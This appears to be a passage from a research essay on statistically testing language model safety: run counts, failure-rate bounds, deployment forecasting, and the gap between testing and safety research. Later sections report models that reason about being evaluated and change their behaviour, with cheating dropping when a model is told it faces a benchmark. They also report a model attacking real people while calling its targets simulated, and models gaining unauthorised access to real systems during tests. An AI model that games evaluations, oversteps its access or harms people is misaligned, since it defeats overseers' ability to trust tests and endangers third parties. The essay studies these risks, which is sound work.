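Sampling is the most obvious source of variation, and developers add it deliberately, but turning it off does not make a model fully repeatable. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server that handles many users' requests in batches may change the order of its calculations from one batch to the next. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response may then change too.

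In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent each request five times at temperature zero. Llama 3.1 8B returned identical text all five times for 73% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 18%.

The judge can also label identical responses differently. Larsen found 154 requests for which Qwen's five responses were identical, and the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, still gave mixed labels to nine of them (6%). For Llama, it gave mixed labels to only one of 643 such requests. Qwen's label changed for 81 requests at temperature zero, so the judge alone caused at least nine of those changes. If it was equally inconsistent on the other requests, it could account for more than half of the 81. Some of this noise was avoidable, because the judge ran at a temperature of 1.

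Finally, a provider may update a model without telling anyone. *AgentAssay* gives a hypothetical example of a customer support agent that routes 93% of queries correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after a silent update. Repeating the test can average out the other sources of variation, but not an update. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) separates flaky results into two kinds: those that are independent and come from one fixed distribution, and those that depend on some changing state. Standard statistical formulas apply directly only to the first kind. If a tester collects half of the responses before an update and half after it, their average does not describe either version of the model.

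### How often refusals change

Larsen's full experiment used 876 harmful requests and four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. The judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests whose responses did not all receive the same label.

| Model | All 20 runs | Five runs at temperature 0 | Five runs at temperature 1 |
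|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Many of these changes were between a refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen used only two labels, the average over all 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial compliance counted as unsafe, and to 11.4% if it counted as safe. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Inconsistency about quoting song lyrics is less worrying than inconsistency about weapons, so the headline figures probably overstate the danger.

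Larsen also reports that a single run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the many-run verdict, meaning the most common label across a request's runs, 92.5% of the time. When all the runs used the same temperature, the figure was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. The many-run verdict is not an independent standard, because the single run is one of the runs that determine it. It is also poorly suited to safety, because if a model refuses a request 19 times and complies once, the verdict is "refuse" and the run that caught the compliance counts as an error. Larsen recommends at least three runs per request for 95% agreement, but a failure that occurs in 5% of runs has an 86% chance of not appearing in three.

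Changes on individual requests matter less for a benchmark's overall score because they partly cancel out. Suppose 200 of the 876 requests each draw an unsafe response 20% of the time and the rest never do. A single pass would find about 40 unsafe responses, or 4.6%, and repeated passes would usually give between 3.3% and 5.8%. If a tester wants only the average failure rate, sending 1,000 different requests once each is generally better than sending 100 requests ten times each. To find out which requests sometimes fail, the tester has to repeat them.

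Larsen did not test larger models, but *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about them from workplace scenarios in which a simulated user tries to get an AI agent to break a policy. The reported failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 3% with one run to 8% when any failure in five runs counted, and the rate for GPT-4o rose from 23% to 42%. If every scenario had been equally risky and the runs independent, the five-run figures would have been about 14% and 73%. The smaller increases suggest that failures were concentrated in certain scenarios. However, the simulated user adapts to the agent's responses, so the input was not identical across runs, and some of the variation came from the user.

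### How many runs are enough

If a request draws an unsafe response with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one unsafe response in n runs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5%, ten runs all pass with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, the tester needs 0.95ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, which takes 59 runs. The number grows quickly as failures become rarer:

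| Unsafe response rate | Chance that ten runs all pass | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 29,956 |

Ordinary tests can fail this rarely too. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) describes 62 flaky tests that researchers ran 10,000 times each. More than half (34) failed no more than once per 1,000 runs, so a developer who reran them a few times would have thought them reliable.

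Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, ran a similar experiment on small language models. For each of 313 harmful requests, sent without any jailbreak, they compared one response, generated by always choosing the top-scoring token, with 10,000 sampled at a temperature of 1. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 1.6% to 74% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.3% to 18% for Olmo 3 7B. Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than Qwen 2.5 7B until the researchers had collected about 1,000 responses per request, and less safe after that.

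These results depend heavily on the judge. If it wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, a request that never drew a harmful response would still have a 63% chance of at least one flag in 10,000 runs. The judge was StrongREJECT, and human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* had rejected many of its flags. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) collected 100 responses to each of 50 requests and found that the share of requests with at least one apparent success was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the evaluator. Some of the responses were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. A person therefore needs to read the flagged responses from long runs, or at least a random sample of them.

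Angell and colleagues reduce the number of runs with importance sampling, an established statistical method for studying rare events. They adjust the model's internal activity to make a version that behaves badly more often, collect responses from it, and then correct for the adjustment:

estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of responses, h is 1 if the judge calls response xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities of that response under the original and adjusted models. Suppose the original model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 runs and the adjusted model gives such responses 200 times as often, or 2% of the time. In 500 runs of the adjusted model, the tester would see about ten harmful responses. Each counts as 1/200, so the estimate is (10/200)/500, which is the correct 0.01%. In 500 runs of the original model, the tester would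 probably see none.

In the experiments, this method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It does not correct the judge's errors and, like RACC, requires access to the model's internal activity.

### Turning many runs into one verdict

Dobslaw and colleagues distinguish an atomic oracle, which judges one response, from an aggregated oracle, which applies the atomic oracle several times and combines the results. The repetitions can be new responses from the model or new verdicts from the judge on the same response, which lets the tester separate noise in the model from noise in the judge. An aggregated oracle can also combine responses to reworded requests, as in metamorphic testing.

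The tester then needs a rule for combining the results. A strict rule fails the model if any run fails. A threshold rule requires, for example, that 90% of runs pass. A third kind describes the spread of results without reducing it to a pass or fail. In the researchers' example, an agent had to create a set of flashcards in a phone app. It succeeded in one of ten runs with GPT-3.5 and in nine of ten with GPT-4o. A threshold of 80% would pass only the GPT-4o version, while a strict rule would fail both.

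Dobslaw and colleagues recommend the strict rule for safety. This makes sense when one violation is unacceptable, but the verdict depends on how many runs the tester makes. A model with a 1% failure rate has a 90% chance of passing a ten-run test and only a 5% chance of passing a 300-run test. The strict rule is also sensitive to the judge's false alarms, because every extra run adds another chance of one. A result therefore means little unless the tester reports the number of runs and checks the judge's flags.

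*AgentAssay* makes the claim about a rate explicit. An ordinary test asserts that the output for input x equals some expected value. The new kind of test asserts:

P(the output for x is acceptable) ≥ θ

Here θ is the lowest pass rate the tester will accept, and the verdict can be pass, fail or inconclusive. Suppose θ is 90% and an agent passes 46 of 50 runs, or 92%. A standard 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate runs from about 81% to 97%. Because that interval includes rates both below and above 90%, the verdict is inconclusive and the tester needs more runs.

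Dobslaw and colleagues examined six popular open-source tools for testing language model applications, including Promptfoo and DeepEval. None had an explicit way to combine the results of repeated runs of the same test and apply a decision rule to them.

### Checking whether a model has got worse

Developers of ordinary software use regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after every change to check whether they have broken anything. A test that passed before and fails now is usually good evidence of a new fault, unless the test is flaky. With a language model, the tester has to compare the failure rates before and after the change.

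*AgentAssay* estimates that detecting a drop of 10 percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop. That is about right for a fall from 90% to 80% if the tester already knows the old rate exactly, but measuring both rates takes about 220 runs of each version. Safety testers often care about much smaller changes. Detecting a rise in unsafe responses from 1% to 2% with the same error risks would take roughly 2,500 responses from each version.

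Running each test many times can be expensive. *AgentAssay* gives the example of 50 scenarios run 100 times each, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 per run. Its own experiments cost much less, at $227 for 7,605 runs, or about three cents per run.

A sequential test saves runs by letting the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *AgentAssay* adapts a version that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose the tester wants to know whether an agent still passes 90% of the time or has fallen to 80%. The tester starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each run:

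- After a pass, multiply the score by 0.8/0.9, or 0.89.
- After a failure, multiply it by 0.2/0.1, or 2.

The score measures how much better the results fit the lower pass rate than the higher one. With the same error risks as before, the tester concludes that the agent has got worse if the score reaches 18, and that it has not if the score falls to about 0.105. Five failures in a row are enough to conclude that it has got worse, and 20 passes in a row are enough to conclude that it has not. If the agent has not changed, the test takes about 54 runs on average, compared with about 100 for a fixed-size test. *AgentAssay* reports 78% fewer runs in its own experiments with five models and three kinds of task.

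The paper also introduces a "behavioural fingerprint", which records features of each run, such as the tools the agent used, instead of only whether it passed. In the experiments, comparing fingerprints detected 86% of changes, while comparing pass rates detected none. But an agent that reaches the same correct result in a different way also has a new fingerprint, so someone still has to decide whether the change matters.

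### What testers and statisticians each supplied

Some testing researchers stopped assuming that tests could be perfectly repeatable before safety researchers began measuring unstable refusals. In 2018, Mark Harman and Peter O'Hearn drew on their experience at Facebook to propose that researchers assume all tests are flaky. Facebook's later score measures how flaky a test is instead of whether it is flaky. *Do Test and Environmental Complexity Increase Flakiness?* (2024), a study of the database system SAP HANA, likewise uses failure rates.

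Testing researchers have also studied programs that are random by design. Dutta, Shi and colleagues (2020) investigated flaky tests in machine learning projects. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026) reports tests that checked the statistical properties of many outputs from random programs. Only 6 of the 123 tests were flaky in practice. A test of a random system can therefore be stable if it checks a distribution and uses enough runs.

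These ideas have carried over to testing applications and agents. *AgentAssay* cites the literature on flaky tests, though it treats variation as a feature of the system instead of a defect to remove. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) makes the same comparison and finds that nobody yet has a comprehensive framework for managing the variation.

In research on refusals, repeated testing seems to have developed separately from software testing. Larsen's paper cites 16 works on language models and machine learning, and none on software testing. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) places its method, a form of stress testing, among studies of response variability, uncertainty and safety benchmarks. AI laboratories have drawn directly on statistics. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic treats a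 benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger population and uses standard methods to calculate the uncertainty in a score and the number of questions needed to compare two models.

Most of the mathematics in both cases came from statistics, including Wald's sequential test and the confidence interval. In 2018, Böhme urged testing researchers to borrow more from statistics, specifically rare-event analysis and extreme value theory, which deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample. Angell and colleagues used both on language models eight years later and cited statisticians for them.

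## What a passed test suite can show

Sending one request hundreds of times shows how often that request draws an unsafe response, but before a release, a developer needs to know how often failures will occur across all the requests users send. Passing every test in a large suite is some evidence about this. Its strength depends on how the testers chose the tests, and on assumptions that are harder to justify for language models than for ordinary programs.

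### From Dijkstra's remark to a number

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra told a NATO conference in 1969 that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." In *Notes on Structured Programming*, he gave the example of a device that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. It has 2^54 possible inputs, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. Any feasible set of tests therefore leaves most inputs untried, and the device could be wrong on any of those.

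Passed tests can still be evidence that failures are rare. To estimate how rare, reliability researchers draw tests at random from an operational profile, the distribution of inputs a system receives in real use. John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories described in 1993 how to build one. For example, if 90% of a cinema's customers are adults, about 90% of the tests of its ticket program should use adult ages.

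Suppose a system fails on a share p of the requests in its profile. As with repeated runs of one request, the chance that n independently drawn requests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives:

p ≈ 3/n

A system with a true failure rate above 3/n would pass all n tests less than one time in 20.

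| Tests, all passed | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

The true failure rate could be far lower, even zero, but the tests alone cannot show that. A single failure in the n tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n. If the developer then retrains the model to remove the failure, the count of tests starts again from zero, because the retrained model is a new system. The limit also holds only if the testers notice every failure. If their judge misses half of them, the limit when no failures are observed doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

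### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Commercial aviation has a much stricter target, which is that catastrophic failures should have a probability below one in a billion per flight-hour (Navaie, 2026, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*). Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 34 years.

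Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected two apparent ways around it. Reliability growth models extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, but they also need too much testing to reach such low failure rates. Running several separately written programs together would help greatly if they failed independently, but Knight and Leveson's experiment had already cast doubt on that independence, and confirming it at such low failure rates is also infeasible.

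Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that someone who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability, and sees it run for a certain time without failing, should give it only about an even chance of running for as long again. A simple version of the calculation treats every failure rate as equally likely at the start. After n passed tests, the chance that the next m requests also succeed is then:

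(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

If all failure rates are considered equally likely before testing, and the tests and later requests are drawn independently from the same distribution, then after 10,000 passed tests there is a 50% chance that the next 10,000 requests will all succeed, and about one chance in 100,000 that the next billion will.

Butler and Finelli called for a major change in how engineers design and verify life-critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini found that evidence about a system's design and how carefully people developed it helps when combined with testing, but not enough to establish the highest levels of reliability. Engineers therefore have to consider how much to depend on software.

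Adding a backup reduces dependence on a passed test suite. Suppose a language model's failure rate is at the limit of 3 in 10,000, and a separate filter misses one unsafe response in 100. If the two fail independently, the filter would reduce the 300,000 failures in a billion requests to 3,000. But a request disguised well enough to get past the model may get past the filter too, so the real benefit could be much smaller.

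Testers can run tests much faster on a language model than on an aircraft, which makes large test suites more practical. But the *AgentAssay* experiments cost three cents per run, and three billion tests at that price would cost about $90 million.

### Estimating what users will ask

The 3/n limit applies to the requests in the profile, and a developer does not know the profile before releasing a model. The profile also changes. Suppose a model fails on one in 1,000 medical questions and never on anything else. If medical questions make up 1% of requests, the overall failure rate is one in 100,000. If hospitals adopt the model and the share rises to 20%, the rate becomes one in 5,000, although the model is the same.

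OpenAI has tried to solve this problem with real conversations. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sampled ChatGPT conversations at random, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next response. A judge then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. The researchers used the share of responses showing each kind to forecast its rate after release, and later compared the forecast with the actual rate. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

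The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For kinds of forbidden content whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction of the change right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. However, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor worked about as well overall, mainly because many of the rates had barely changed.

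The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a search tool as if it were a calculator. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. The simulated setting, including its tools, differed from the real one. Without such differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A realistic test environment therefore seems to matter more than changes in what users ask from one release to the next.

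This method uses the same logic as testing from an operational profile. Williams and colleagues instead relate it to earlier work on how changing a deployed learning system would have changed its results, so the idea seems to have developed independently.

Outside evaluators cannot see private conversations, so in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They regenerated about 100,000 responses with each of five newer models. They note that a failure with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size, which is the 3/n rule. Forecasts were wrong by a factor of 3.6 on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. That is accurate enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones, but not to show that a failure rate is below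 a strict limit.

A failure rate can also mislead by counting situations in which the failure could not have happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. A search of about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to cybersecurity, found no others as severe. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. But Anthropic had found three of the four in a set of about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. The second rate is much more useful for judging the risk of giving a model internet access in such a test.

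### Attackers, unequal harms and long tasks

Random testing does not simulate users who search for failures on purpose. Suppose a wording gets past a model's refusals but occurs only once in 100 million ordinary requests. A suite of 10,000 random tests has one chance in 10,000 of including it. If someone finds the wording and posts it online, thousands of people could use it the next day. Red-teaming is a better way to look for such requests, but 10,000 failed attacks do not limit the success rate of future attacks to 3 in 10,000, because they are not a random sample of what later attackers will try.

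A failure rate also doesn't measure how much harm each failure does. Suppose a minor failure causes one unit of harm and happens once in 10,000 requests, while a catastrophic one causes a million units and happens once in 100 million. The catastrophic failure accounts for 100 times as much expected harm, yet a suite of 10,000 tests would almost certainly miss it. Testers can set a separate limit on the failure rate for each level of severity, but checking the strictest limits takes the most tests. For this reason, Navaie argues that safety research should focus on the worst cases instead of average performance.

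Agents add another difficulty because they act over many steps. If each step failed independently at a rate of 3 in 10,000, an agent would fail at least once in 26% of thousand-step tasks. Real steps are not independent. An agent that misreads an instruction early may repeat the mistake throughout the task, and several steps that are each acceptable may together do harm. Testers therefore need to measure failures per task, and whole tasks are much slower and more expensive to test than single responses.

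OpenAI reports that it paused internal use of a new model after incidents on long tasks. It concluded that tests should match real use in both the kind and the length of tasks. Building tests from its own incidents led to safer behaviour in later use. WildChat's conversations are mostly short. Sheahan and Carroll found that their forecasting errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of failure most closely linked to agents.

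### What forecasts and safety cases can add

Extrapolation can reduce the number of tests a developer needs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic estimated the probability that each test request would draw a particular bad response. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of requests grew, so they could forecast failures at up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. A suite of 10,000 requests could then support a forecast for up to about 10 million. The forecast assumes that future requests resemble those in the test, and it covers only behaviours that the testers chose to measure.

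A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides this claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Companies have long prepared safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. For a language model, the evidence might include red-teaming results, an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use, and tests of its filter. A reader can then see which claims depend on testing and which assumptions connect the tests to real use.

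Some safety cases are arguments that a model cannot cause a certain kind of harm. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, applies this kind of argument to scheming, in which a model knowingly and deceptively pursues an aim its developer does not share. The researchers tested whether Gemini models could work out facts about their own situation and get around oversight. They argue that a model that fails these tests very likely could not scheme successfully in use.

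Such an argument deals well with attackers and changing profiles, because a model that lacks an ability lacks it whatever users ask. But it depends on the tests drawing out the model's full ability, and it stops working once a model passes them. Other safety cases could rely on monitoring a model in use, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

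A safety case also depends on the quality of its evidence, which outsiders seldom check. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or red-team study of its main claim. The sample is tiny and only one person classified the papers, but such citations still cannot be common. Navaie does not think any finite set of tests could prove a general-purpose model safe, but he thinks better standards of evidence can make safety claims easier to check and challenge.

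### Volkswagen and the assumption that tests are neutral

All of these methods assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Testers of ordinary programs rarely had to state this assumption, although people can write software that recognises a test.

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests. Regulators ran these tests in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and following a standard pattern of speeds. The car's software detected these conditions from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned on the full emissions controls. On the road, the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The US Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused the company in 2015, after researchers at West Virginia University had measured emissions on real roads. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

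No number of laboratory tests would have revealed the problem, because the cars' emissions really were low during those tests. The 3/n limit would have applied only to cars in laboratories. The road tests revealed the problem because they compared the same cars in the laboratory and on the road.

The Volkswagen case is only a partial precedent, because its engineers deliberately wrote code to detect emissions tests, and investigators could look for that code and ask who had put it there. A language model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, and nobody can find a line of code responsible. The developer may also not know whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

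### Considering a test and behaving differently

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), a report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, describes pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In one test, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

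The 96% figure does not by itself show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently. A model can raise the possibility that it is being tested, reject it, and carry on. It can also decide that it probably is being tested and still do what it would have done otherwise, as it should under Anthropic's constitution.

The figure also needs to be compared with the rate in real use. Flagging 96% of tests as likely tests would barely help a model distinguish them from real conversations if it also flagged 95% of those, but would help a great deal if it flagged only 1%. Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's models flagged conversations as tests about as often in simulated deployments as in real use, and far more often in traditional tests.

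To show changed behaviour, researchers have to vary what the model believes about its situation while keeping the task the same, or compare matching situations in tests and real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) did both at OpenAI, in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They studied how six models working as agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real situations, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which did better in tests. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation was measuring changed their success rates substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions changed them in opposite directions.

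A small experiment on a newer model found a larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Telling the earlier Fable 5.1 the same thing reduced its cheating only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative.

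The two results are compatible. The experiments used different models, and the line added in the second one mentioned behaviour, so it may have revealed what the test was measuring as well as that it was a test. Fable 5.2 rarely cheated when the temptation was obvious, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, so the low rate does not show that it is generally honest.

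Models can also behave worse when they believe they are being tested. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The belief may therefore have been an excuse for the attacks rather than their cause. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real.

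Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer than the 96% figure to measuring an effect. Investigators examined the model's internal activity and found signs in 43% of transcripts that treating the situation as a test had shaped a specific choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company says little about whether these choices made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

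### How recognition weakens the limit

The worst case for a tester is a model that behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share d of n tests, only the other n × (1 − d) tests provide any evidence about its behaviour in real use, and the limit becomes:

p ≈ 3 / [n × (1 − d)]

If a model recognises 96% of 10,000 passed tests (d = 96%), only the other 400 count. The upper limit on its failure rate then rises from 0.03% to 0.75%, which allows up to 7.5 million failures in a billion requests. This calculation assumes that the unrecognised tests are typical of real use. It is not an estimate for Mythos 5.2, because considering whether something is a test is different from recognising that it is one, and nobody has shown that the model hides its failures. If a model recognised every test, passing them would set no limit on its failure rate.

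In an earlier evaluation, AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it did not conclude that models would never do so. It had tested only a limited number of scenarios, and could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated. In interviews with 25 experts for AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, researchers disagreed about whether scenarios staged to tempt a model into misbehaving provide meaningful evidence.

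Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations, as OpenAI does in its simulations. They can also monitor models after release, which corresponds to testing cars on the road. By then, though, any failure affects real users. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short. Audits of models with planted hidden behaviour can help check whether these methods would catch a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

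## Why the two research communities stayed largely separate

Testing researchers and safety researchers have worked on many of the same problems, such as unreliable judges and planted faults, often without citing each other. Nobody appears to have measured how often ideas or people move between the two fields, and the evidence that they stayed separate comes from surveys of evaluation research, a few reference lists and the accounts of people who know both fields.

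### Six traditions of AI evaluation

*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) makes the most direct claim that a divide exists, describing research on testing AI as two "largely independent directions". In its account, software engineering researchers study whether AI components work correctly and reliably, while AI researchers study safety, privacy, fairness and ethical risks. The two directions overlap somewhat in practice, since testing researchers designed ASTRAL, LEST and RACC to study harmful requests.

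Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, sorted more than 125 papers into six traditions according to their goals, methods and research culture:

| Tradition | Papers | Typical aim |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | 72 | Compare systems on standard tasks |
| Exploratory | 18 | Check a hypothesis about how a system behaves |
| Construct-oriented | 15 | Measure an underlying ability, as psychologists do |
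| Safety "evals" | 13 | Find harmful behaviour, often by red-teaming |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | 10 | Give guarantees about safety or reliability |
| Real-world impact | 4 | Measure what happens when people use a system |

The numbers add up to 132 because a few papers belong to more than one tradition.

The group of ten draws mainly on formal verification, though it sounds like software testing. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. Most of the group's papers concern self-driving vehicles or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Its researchers often come from control theory, whereas those in the "evals" group often come from security and biology. Both groups want assurance that a system is safe, and both look at the worst results, either alongside the average or instead of it. The verification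 papers usually compare behaviour with an objective standard, while the "evals" papers often rely on human judgement.

These numbers don't measure how large each tradition is, because Burden and colleagues picked the papers by hand, concentrated on the previous five years and looked for works that differed from one another. They also grouped papers by similar goals and methods instead of by who cites whom. They do report that the traditions often develop in isolation and researchers seldom combine them, though leading developers use both benchmarks and "evals".

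Even surveys that set out to connect fields can omit software testing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) brings together research on whether benchmarks measure what they should and research on alignment failures, two areas it describes as usually separate. It divides the relevant literature into eight streams, which include judge reliability, red-teaming and governance but not software testing.

### How someone could measure the gap

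No published study seems to have counted citations between software testing and AI safety research, or papers written jointly by researchers from the two fields. *Mapping the Structure and Evolution of Software Testing Research* (2021), which describes itself as the first bibliometric study of software testing, analyses which keywords appear together in testing papers to show how topics within the field are connected. It does not measure the field's links to AI safety.

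Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, but much of their method would work for software testing and language model safety. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, then used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. They linked coauthors and found that 83% of the links joined people in the same field, compared with the roughly 50% expected if two groups of equal size mixed freely. To test whether chance could explain this, they repeatedly shuffled the authors' field labels and recalculated the figure.

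Roytburg and Miller's data can't show how separate testing and safety research are, because none of the 12 conferences is a software engineering conference. A study of this divide would have to add some, such as ICSE and ISSTA. It should probably also include preprints and research blogs, which Roytburg and Miller left out, because a good deal of safety research appears there. They preferred joint papers to citations as a sign of contact because they considered citations noisier. For this purpose, citations would be at least as useful, since researchers can adopt an idea without working with the person who had it.

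### The reference lists of four papers

Anyone can make a much smaller check by reading reference lists. The table does this for two safety papers and two testing papers. Its last column counts the safety papers' references to software testing research and the testing papers' references to research on harmful requests, jailbreaks, safety filters or alignment.

| Paper | Field | References | References to the other field |
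|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues, on AuditBench | Safety | 44 | 0 |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Safety | 39 | 0 |
| Moshood and colleagues, on LEST | Testing | 50 | 17 |
| Wei and colleagues, on RACC | Testing | 86 | More than 40 |

Another reader might classify a few of the references differently, but the contrast would remain. Wei and colleagues cite basic work on alignment, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow written principles. Moshood and colleagues mostly cite work on attacks, benchmarks and filters. Neither testing paper cites research specifically on models that hide their aims.

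Four papers are too few to estimate how often either field cites the other. Even if half of all safety papers cited testing research, two chosen at random would both lack such citations a quarter of the time, and these papers were not chosen at random. There is also at least one clear exception, since Fluri and colleagues cited the metamorphic testing literature when they checked models for contradictions.

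The imbalance arises partly because testing researchers have to cite any safety benchmark they use, whereas safety researchers can build a judge without using anything from software testing. Still, the testing researchers evidently knew the safety literature well. If that is true more widely, the main question is why safety researchers made so little use of testing research.

### Using language models to write tests

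Language models gave testing researchers other work to do, which was using the models to help test software. *Large Language Models for Software Testing*, a research roadmap, found 14 papers on such work from 2023 and 84 from 2024. Of the 130 papers it collected, 40 are about writing tests for small units of code, 28 about testing at higher levels, such as whole systems, and 26 about producing oracles. In *LLMs*, a keynote at the testing conference ICST, Bertolino (2025) called this work "the new big thing". She also co-wrote the roadmap, so her view is not independent evidence.

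The roadmap's search covered only papers that use language models as tools, so it cannot show that testing researchers neglected testing the models themselves. A study has to count papers on both topics to find out whether one is displacing the other. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) takes a better approach to trends in software engineering by including research unrelated to AI. It also notes that researchers had applied AI to most stages of software development before the current models.

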